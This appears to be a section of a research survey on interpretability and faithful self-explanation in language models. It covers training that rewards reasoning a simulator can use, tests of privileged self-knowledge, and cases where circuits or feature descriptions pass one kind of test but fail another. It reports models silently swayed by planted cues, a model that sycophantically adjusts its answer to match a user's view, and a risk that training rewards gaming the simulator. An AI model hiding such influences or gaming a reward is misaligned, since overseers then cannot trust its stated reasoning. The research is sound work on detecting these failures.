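*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that activations carry influences that models seldom mention. The researchers asked two small models to judge who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, sometimes adding a suggestion that it was the person who wrote the account. The suggestion reduced one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and the other's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The researchers found at least 113 acknowledgements of the suggestion in 500 responses from the first model and only 4 in 500 from the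 second.

To locate the suggestion's influence, Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit the activations so that the model's next-word probabilities would match those it would have had with the suggestion added or removed. The edits that mattered most were often on the words of the question and on spaces, line breaks and punctuation. When the researchers then patched the model's own activations at those positions, they reproduced a substantial part of the suggestion's effect, including changes in how the model described the dispute and sometimes in its final answer.

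A tool that reads activations one token at a time could easily miss an influence spread over spaces and punctuation. But to train their network, Im and colleagues needed the model's outputs with and without the suggestion. Their method can help explain a change someone has already measured, whereas a CHIVE simulator has to use one conversation to predict the change.

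## Can models be trained to explain or predict themselves better?

The tools in the CHIVE study left a simulator to work out which part of a prompt had caused a behaviour. Another approach is to train the model itself to report the cause. Researchers can do this without knowing the full explanation. They can change an input, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes, which gives them a fact the model should be able to report.

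### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

*Counterfactual Simulation Training* (CST) rewards a model when its chain of thought helps a simulator predict its answer to a related question. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, mostly test it with planted cues, which are remarks that may sway the model's answer. The method has five steps:

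1. The researchers add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The second input is the same question without the cue.
2. The target model reasons about each input and answers it. Suppose it chooses B with the cue and A without it.
3. A simulator reads the question with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer without the cue. If the reasoning covers only the subject of the question, the simulator will probably predict B and be wrong. It also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning, as a baseline.
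4. If the prediction in step 3 was wrong, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence. The copy has up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to predict A.
5. The target model trains on both versions, so that it becomes more likely to write the helpful reasoning and less likely to write the unhelpful original.

The researchers repeat the last four steps for up to six rounds. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents errors, the loss for each pair of versions is:

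loss = −R × log p(helpful) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unhelpful))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a version of the reasoning together with its answer. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning determined whether the prediction was right, so those cases count most.

This objective doesn't discourage a model from following cues. In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the matter was minor and agreed with the user. After training, it still agreed, but it first wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate, and then that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view. A simulator could tell from the new reasoning that the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

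### Planted cues and general questions

With planted cues, the simulator must detect which answers the cue has changed. Hase and Potts score it by the *G-mean*, the square root of recall times specificity. Recall is the share of changed answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers that it labels as unchanged. A simulator that labels every answer as unchanged has a G-mean of 0, even if it is usually right because cues rarely change answers.

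On MMLU exam questions, CST raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by 35 points. The gains on four other sets of questions, about logic, ethics and law, ranged from 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The baseline without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning, not the answers. Describing the test to another model, Qwen3-235B, raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

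The second set of experiments used general questions. A language model wrote a question related to each original, for example by replacing "most" with "least". The researchers kept only the questions on which the target model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. CST raised the simulator's accuracy on these questions by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets, the reasoning became more useful. Its improvement over the baseline grew from 1.5 points before training to 2.4 and 3.0 points afterwards. On the other two sets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

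The figures of 35 and 2 come from different measures, which exaggerates the gap. If a cue changes a fifth of a model's answers, raising recall from 12% to 87% adds 15 points to the simulator's accuracy, which is still far more than 2.

Even with planted cues, the training worked well only when the cue recommended an answer. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean on such cues rose from 34% to 72%. On *dissuading* cues, which argue against an answer (for example, a fake code comment that marks an option as incorrect), it rose only from 53% to 57%. The researchers had trained the model on these same cues, and it learned the training examples perfectly but could not apply what it had learned to new questions. Hase and Potts suggest that this reflects language models' known difficulty with negation.

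Another experiment may explain why general questions are so much harder. Hase and Potts put the cue in the second question instead of the first, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen, and could only guess which kind to mention. A general follow-up question can change almost anything about the original, so the model again doesn't know which of the many factors behind its answer to explain.

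A planted cue removes this difficulty because it is one obvious influence, and the training teaches the model to check for it. Success with planted cues therefore shows that a model can learn to report a kind of influence that researchers already know about, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can identify influences nobody has thought of. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two settings, and Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between their results as evidence that planted cues may overstate how well a method works in general.

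### Training on behaviour from ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments as training data. Each example continues a conversation with a yes-or-no question about the model's own response, such as whether its description of randomNum would change if "max" and "min" became "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples from investigations by Claude Opus. To rule out that a model improves only by learning from a stronger one, they also trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on about 40,000 examples from its own investigations.

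They then tested both models on planted cues, which were not part of the training. In one test, the cue was the user's opinion about a personal dispute, and in the other it was a suggested answer to an exam question. Removing the cue changed the answer in half the cases. The table shows how often each model predicted a change when there was one ("hits") and when there wasn't ("false alarms"). Claude Opus 4.8 made the same predictions as an outside reader.

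| Model making the prediction | Opinion: hits | Opinion: false alarms | Exam: hits | Exam: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

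Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change almost every time, and the larger model almost never did. After training, both were better at telling cases with a change from cases without one, although the larger model still missed most of the changes.

The training also carried over to new investigations, some from ordinary conversations and others from simulated ones in which an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. On every set, both models came within 0.03 AUC-ROC of Opus 4.8. When the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out, both models slightly outperformed Opus 4.8, mainly on claims whose mechanism was vague. Earlier training of this kind had not transferred as broadly. But the models only answer questions about an edit that someone has already proposed, and that person could run the edit instead.

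An open-ended explanation would be more useful because it could reveal a cause the user hadn't considered. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to write reports that list the causes of a behaviour, each with a supporting experiment. On planted cues, the larger model's accuracy in identifying whether the cue was a cause rose from 59% to 68%, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. In the opinion test, its reports listed the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected the behaviour and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

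For the new investigations, five simulators used the models' reports to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because the models confidently described specific edits and were often wrong about their effects. The models seem to have learned to write specific, confident reports more easily than accurate ones. A weak simulator can still benefit from a partly correct explanation, but a strong one already predicts well from the conversation, so trusting the explanation is more likely to make its predictions worse.

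### Does a model know things about itself that others can't learn?

A model that predicts itself well may have learned the patterns in its behaviour from the training examples, which any other model could also do. *Privileged access* would mean that the model also has information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised the usual test of whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour. They train two models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, then have both predict what the first will do on new tasks. For example, Llama 70B might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", so the correct prediction for the second character of its response would be "u". If Llama has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour more accurately than the second model does.

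Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a similar test in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Their models predicted how removing a hint from an exam question, or patching the target model's activations, would affect the target model's answer. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

| Study | Target model | What the models predicted | Target model's own accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
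|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Llama 70B | Features of short responses | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | GPT-4o | Features of short responses | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Llama 70B | Its own sycophancy | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Effect of a patch | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

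The first two rows rule out the explanation that one model is simply better at the task, since each was better at predicting itself. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, so more training data didn't close the gap. But self-prediction failed on longer outputs, such as when a model had to predict the main character's name in a story it would write. The advantage also disappeared when models predicted their own sycophancy, including whether a hint would sway them. That result is hard to reconcile with the large advantage Li and colleagues found on a similar question.

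Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test on their claims about prompt edits, with nearly the same pair of models as Li and colleagues. Neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama 3.1 8B predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, with behaviours this varied, both models may need many more examples to learn the target's general habits before private information makes a difference.

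Even if a model predicts its own behaviour clearly better than another model does, it may not be doing so by examining itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in the two models' training data or biases could be enough to produce the advantage. For example, Llama's predictions about itself share the biases that shape its behaviour, while GPT-4o has to correct for its own biases to predict Llama.

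A third task from Li and colleagues supports this objection. Models had to describe what activates a given internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a map between its activations and those of Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains another better when their activations are more alike. A closely related model can therefore share what they call privileged access.

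### Swapping in another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues looked for privileged access in the self-explanations models give without special training. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then measured the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) again. The simulators came from outside both families.

| Target models | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remained |
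|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning text that only the target model had. But the Gemma models, which don't write such text, still had an advantage, although it was the smallest.

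The other model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the benefit of a self-explanation therefore comes from information about why a capable model might give that answer, rather than why the target model did. The remaining few points are specific to the target model, but they could reflect either its general habits or knowledge of how it reached the answer.

### Truer explanations or a better fit to the simulator?

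CST scores the simulator against the target model's actual answers, so a false account that leads to wrong predictions earns no reward. But a model can earn more reward without describing itself more accurately, for example by changing its behaviour. On two of the general question sets, the simulator's predictions improved only because the model had become more consistent. Hase and Potts also warn that giving too much weight to helpful reasoning can make the model follow cues more often, because each rewarded example contains both an admission of influence and an answer that the cue influenced. They chose a weight of 5 partly to limit this effect.

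A model could also learn which phrases a particular simulator responds to. When Hase and Potts trained with the reward but no rewriting, the reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words on average and the G-mean on unfamiliar cues levelled off at about 67%. With rewriting, the length barely changed and the G-mean reached 81%. This suggests that the model learned something more general from rewriting than how to score well with the simulator on familiar cues. In the main experiments, however, the same simulator guided the training and scored the results. Testing the trained model's reasoning on a different simulator, or on people, would be a better check.

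Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training reward, which would carry a similar risk. Explanations helped partly by correcting the simulators' tendency to predict too many changes, so a model could earn reward just by making every answer sound unlikely to change. Stronger simulators would reduce this risk. Without explanations, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly predicted a change less than half as often as Qwen3-32B.

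Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested more directly whether trained explanations describe the model or imitate the training examples. They trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its answer would change if a certain cue were removed, using examples based on its behaviour before training. The training slightly changed that behaviour, so some of the examples became false. If the model had only learned to imitate the examples, its explanations should still match its old behaviour.

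The explanations mostly matched the model's new behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanation fitted the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints in exam questions, 82% for judgements of personal disputes and 63% for refusals of requests. This happened only when the training included a penalty for departing from the original behaviour. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. A similar penalty in Karvonen and colleagues' training preserved the model's behaviour but did not improve its predictions.

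Guo and colleagues also patched activations from one exam question into another and compared the effect on the model's answer with the effect on its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across layers and text positions, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation draws on some of the same internal computation as the answer. Some correlation is expected because both prompts contain the same question and hint, but that doesn't explain why the penalty made it so much stronger.

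These results are the best evidence that training can make a model's explanations more accurate, not just more convincing. But the question names the single factor being tested, so the model never has to find the cause itself.

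## When do the two criteria disagree?

The intervention test and the forecasting test often agree. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the variable for a city's country controlled the model's answer and helped researchers forecast which answers to altered questions would be right. GPT-5.2's stated reason in the car-crash dilemma failed both tests when swapping the victims' genders reversed the model's choice. The table lists cases where the tests disagree.

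| | Helps to forecast behaviour | Does not help, or misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the intervention test | The country variable in Llama 3 8B | Simplified attention heads, on new kinds of input; a circuit for choosing between two names, on altered prompts |
| Fails the intervention test | Attention heads that track nested brackets; attention heads that pick out the main verb of a sentence | GPT-5.2's stated reason in the car-crash dilemma |

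The same explanation can fall in different cells for different inputs. Some disagreements arise because the intervention used familiar inputs, while the forecast was about shifted ones.

### Attention heads that predict a rule without supporting it

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The models could learn either of two rules. Under the *counting rule*, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The *nesting rule* adds that the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones at any point in the string. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j, and n is the length of the string, the rules are:

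counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Valid | Valid | Training |
|)))( | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
|)(() | Valid | Invalid | Shifted test only |

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could get a perfect score with either. The shifted strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in an order that could not be matched, so a model's answers on them showed which rule it had learned.

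The models had one, two or three layers and differed in their training settings and random starting points. All of them classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the 1,000 shifted strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, which is close to following the nesting rule. Unexpectedly, 18 one-layer models judged the shifted strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones.

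Li and colleagues examined a model's attention heads to forecast which rule it would follow. Each head gives every position in the string a weight, and the researchers used the weights it gives from the end of the string, where the model outputs its answer. They call a position a *violation* if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones up to that point. In `())(()`, the only violation is the third bracket. A *hierarchical head* separates violations from other positions, by giving one group higher weights than the other, on at least 80% of the strings that contain both.

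Models with these heads usually learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected more than half of the shifted strings. However, about a third of the models that rejected more than half had no such head. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

A forecaster might not need to look inside the model, because the number of layers and the *weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights, strongly influenced which rule it learned. Forecasts from these training settings alone reached an AUC-ROC of 0.95 on held-out models, compared with 0.85 for forecasts from the heads. But when the held-out models had a combination of layers and weight decay that none of the other models had, forecasts from the settings scored 0.54, little better than guessing, while those from the heads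 still scored 0.73. Five simple statistics of the attention weights, none of which involves nesting, predicted about as well as the heads in both tests.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads helped to carry out the rule. They made every head in a model attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the network alone. The effect depended on the type of hierarchical head:

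- *Violation-detecting heads* always give violations more weight. Models with these heads became worse at rejecting the shifted strings, as one would expect if the heads supported the nesting rule.
- *Sign-matching heads* give violations more weight only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise favour the other positions. Models with these heads became better at rejecting the shifted strings.

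Both types of head were about equally associated with the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads worked against it. The pattern was weaker but still held when the researchers ablated one head at a time. It also held when they replaced each head's weights with its average weights.

This disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because for the ablation results Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the shifted strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the shifted ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce accuracy on shifted strings. So the heads that work against the rule are good indicators of it, but a forecaster would not always have identified them in advance.

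The experiment also shows that an ablation on familiar inputs may reveal little about behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Equalising the attention weights lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed many models' behaviour on the shifted strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Someone who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

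### Heads that predict a rule and have no effect on it

Li and colleagues found another mismatch in 79 language models that turn statements into questions. This requires moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. A model could move either the first auxiliary in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. These rules agree on "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", and the training data contained only sentences on which they agree. They differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

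The researchers looked for attention heads that, on at least 80% of familiar sentences, put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. They found at least one such head in the first three layers of 59 of the 79 models. These heads predicted which models would move the main auxiliary on the new sentences, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. Training settings cannot explain this, because the models differed in little except their random seeds.

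Ablating the heads changed the average probability that a model gave to the main auxiliary on the new sentences by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and every model remained perfect on familiar sentences. The heads therefore predicted the rule but had no detectable role in applying it, and unlike the sign-matching heads, they did not work against it. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket task as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

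### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

The opposite mismatch can occur when researchers simplify a network to make it easier to understand. A head's activations may vary along dozens of directions, and researchers often keep only the few along which they vary most. Replacing the original activations with the simplified ones is an intervention. If the model's predictions stay the same, the discarded detail made no difference on the inputs tested.

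*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the match holds on new kinds of input. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to complete strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the matching opening bracket. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing a *query*, a list of numbers computed at the current position, with a *key* computed at each earlier position. The researchers simplified the queries and keys using 1,000 training strings.

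When reduced to four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original got about 75% of predictions right. A simplified version with eight directions did worse on some of these strings, especially at depths of 11 and 12, where the original was usually right. Anyone who used the simplified model to forecast the original's behaviour would have underestimated how accurate the original is on new strings. Grouping the queries and keys into clusters, another common simplification, led to similar gaps.

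In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's spread of attention with a rule that puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position. The rule does not depend on any sample of data, and it matched the original well on new arrangements of brackets. On the deeper strings, it slightly overstated the model's accuracy, because the original sometimes made mistakes by spreading its attention over other positions.

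The researchers found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java functions, then simplified one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was clearest for a head that helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the code. When a model was predicting a repeated name, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

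The gap was smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from the nearby text. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. A simplified model is therefore most likely to mislead when the task requires one precise piece of information from elsewhere in the input.

### Does a circuit survive a change of prompt?

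Circuits raise the same problem, because researchers usually find and test a circuit on prompts of a single format. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the best-known one, GPT-2 Small's circuit for the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues also used, which has sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit's 26 attention heads are supposed to carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left. To test the circuit, researchers replace the activity along each path outside it with its average value and check that the model still scores "Mary" above "John" by about the same margin.

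In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) devised prompts on which the algorithm should fail. One type adds that "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John giving away the drink. Both names now appear twice, so the algorithm would discard both. Another type mentions Mary three times. The table gives the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the right name, for the full model and for the isolated circuit. A value of 2.12 means odds of about 8 to 1 for "Mary".

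| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still scored the right name higher, but by a smaller margin. A forecaster who relied on the three-step algorithm would have expected the model to fail, while one who ran the isolated circuit would have expected the margin to shrink only slightly. The explanation had passed its intervention test on the original prompts, but neither version of it predicted the model's behaviour on the new ones.

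Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's confidence to how the test isolates it. Some of the circuit's heads detect repeated names. In the original prompts, only John is repeated, so the circuit includes only the paths that lead to these heads from John's second mention. When the test removes all other paths, the heads can no longer detect that Mary is repeated too. They always mark John as the name to avoid, which happens to be correct. In the full model, one of the heads that suppress repeated names divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

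The circuit needed only a small repair. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found that the model reused all 26 heads. Adding 10 connections to the original 110 brought the circuit's preference to 0.77 of the model's on the prompts with two Marys, and adding 20 brought it to 0.78 on those with three. Their conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well is fair as a statement about which parts the model uses, but they had to study the new prompts to learn which connections to add. They also found that the model did better when the right name came first, which does not follow from the three-step algorithm.

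A circuit with a good average score can still fail on some prompts, even ones in the original format. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared three circuits with the full model on a million pairs of inputs per task. The worst matches were much worse than the average, although the circuit for a task about comparing numbers did better than the other two.

### Newer tests on larger models

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran transfer tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They checked whether a circuit from one variant worked on a second variant about as well as the second variant's own circuit did. The circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs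 of variants, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7.

In one task, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what is in one of the boxes. A circuit found on questions about the first item in the list reproduced 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's preference for the right answer on questions of that kind, but only 27% on questions about the eighth item. Most people would call these the same task, so they would have no reason to expect the explanation to fail for later items.

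Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score well because it combines two mechanisms. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the full model, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box questions. A single circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits. Most of its connections came from one or both of those circuits. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model handles every input in the test the same way, and a forecaster would need to know which mechanism the model will use on a new input.

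The mechanism sometimes depends on details of a prompt that a reader would hardly notice. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with two names and found that the circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2, a prompt's cluster depended heavily on the order of the names, while in a small Pythia model it depended on minor differences in wording.

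However, circuits can look different and still make the same predictions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from an earlier sequence. They used groups of prompts that differed in how common their tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, but each worked roughly as well on the other groups' prompts as on its own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups' circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

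This result is compatible with the many failures Rai and colleagues found. One of their four tasks also involved continuing a repeated sequence, and all nine pairs of variants for that task transferred in both directions. Copying may depend on a mechanism that works for almost any content, unlike tracking which item is in which box. The two studies also made different kinds of changes, since Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the tokens were.

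Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends on how strict the test is. Some researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including ones that the search did not select. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit may therefore pass an intervention test partly because of connections that the explanation leaves out.

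### When a feature is active and what it does

A description of a neuron or feature may predict when it will be active without predicting how it affects the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL for both. Even the top-scoring descriptions were only moderately good at predicting activity. Their scores had been so high partly because ordinary text rarely includes the cases where an overly broad description fails. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description can get a perfect score on a small sample of text, which probably won't contain "2001", but if half the test sentences contain "2001", it will be wrong on half of them.

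For the intervention test, the researchers chose tasks that depend on the concept in a neuron's description. For neurons described as responding to numbers, for example, they used sentences that require converting miles to kilometres or comparing two dates. They copied the neurons' activations from one sentence into another and checked whether the model's answer for the second sentence changed to match the first. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than neurons chosen at random.

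Neurons whose measured activity closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect on the output. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the words most closely produced about 80% of the total effect. So in this experiment, good predictors of activity identified neurons that mattered for the output. GPT-4's descriptions were weak on both tests, and their poor predictions may partly explain their lack of causal effect.

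Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, provide clearer evidence of a split. They studied neurons and sparse autoencoder features in four language models and gave each description two tests:

- In the *input test*, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the first five.
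- In the *output test*, the researchers amplify the feature while the model writes. Another language model then has to pick out the resulting text from three sets, two of which come from amplifying other features. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Researchers usually describe a feature from the text that activates it most. They can instead describe it from the words it makes more likely, which they find either by reading them off the network's weights or by amplifying the feature and measuring the change. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the usual descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time, and those based on the weights 71%. The order reversed on the output test. For one set of features in Gemma-2 2B, for example, the usual descriptions passed 49% of the time and those based on the weights 57%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which several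 input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on intervention.

In many cases, one description is right about when a feature is active and the other is right about how it affects what the model writes. For example, one feature is active mainly on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war, which suggests that it contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone would need both descriptions to predict both when the feature is active and what the model would then write. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

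Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the remaining 46%, one description was a more general version of the other or the two described complementary aspects of the feature.

### Why an explanation can pass one test and fail the other

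Some internal patterns are by-products of training. As a network learns a rule, it may also develop a head that reflects the rule but isn't needed to apply it, or even interferes with it. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. Hair colour can help predict the response, but dyeing someone's hair would not change it. A by-product helps predict behaviour only while it accompanies the rule, and a different training process could separate them.

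Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads are either by-products of this kind or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They rule out that the heads are remnants of an earlier stage of training, because weight decay tends to remove such remnants and the heads were more common in models trained with it. The first-bracket rule does look like a remnant. It appeared in 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay and in none of those trained with it, and many other one-layer models seemed to pass through it during training. A mechanism with no visible effect on familiar inputs can therefore still determine what a model does on new ones.

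When researchers ablate an important part of a model, backup components can take over and make that part look unimportant. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* found several heads with overlapping functions. Li and colleagues suspect that their models had backups that worked on familiar strings but were unreliable on shifted ones, which would explain why the same ablation had such different effects. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. The same caution applies to their own question-forming models, where other heads may have compensated for the ablated ones.

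Redundancy can also make the search for circuits arbitrary. If either of two connections would be enough, a method that removes unnecessary connections will keep one and discard the other, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this is why their circuits looked different but worked the same way. But *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated the search on random resamples of the same data and found that the resulting circuits differed in structure and also matched the full model less well.

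A simplification or a circuit can also omit something because it made no difference in the data the researchers used. In the bracket-completion models, one of the strongest directions in the activations showed whether the current nesting depth was odd or even. That direction and a few others were enough for familiar strings, but the models relied on finer detail to handle new ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that adding unfamiliar examples to the data used for the simplification could help in some cases. It would not always be enough, because a feature can determine the output but account for little of the variation in the activations. The circuit for the two names left out the paths from Mary's second mention because the original prompts mentioned her only once.

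Finally, an intervention can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The isolated circuit was more confident than the full model because the test had removed information that would have lowered its confidence. Forcing every head to attend equally to all positions also creates an unnatural state, which might explain some of the improvement in the bracket models. Li and colleagues reduced this concern by getting the same result with average attention weights, although these are also artificial. The output test for features amplifies a feature beyond its usual level, so it may exaggerate an effect that is small in ordinary text.

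### How far do results from small models generalise?

The bracket models have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and the question-forming models about 19 million. Their small size made the experiments possible. Li and colleagues knew in advance which rules a model might learn, could construct inputs that distinguished them, and could train hundreds of models to see which internal patterns went with which rule. Developers of a large language model have only a few comparable models to study and seldom know which rules it might have learned. Li and colleagues also expect single attention heads to be less informative in larger networks.

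These experiments can show that a type of disagreement is possible, but not how common it is. The 96% figure for hierarchical heads, for example, describes one population of models on a task designed to allow two solutions. Friedman and colleagues tested small models on a few tasks and simplified only one component at a time. They note that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

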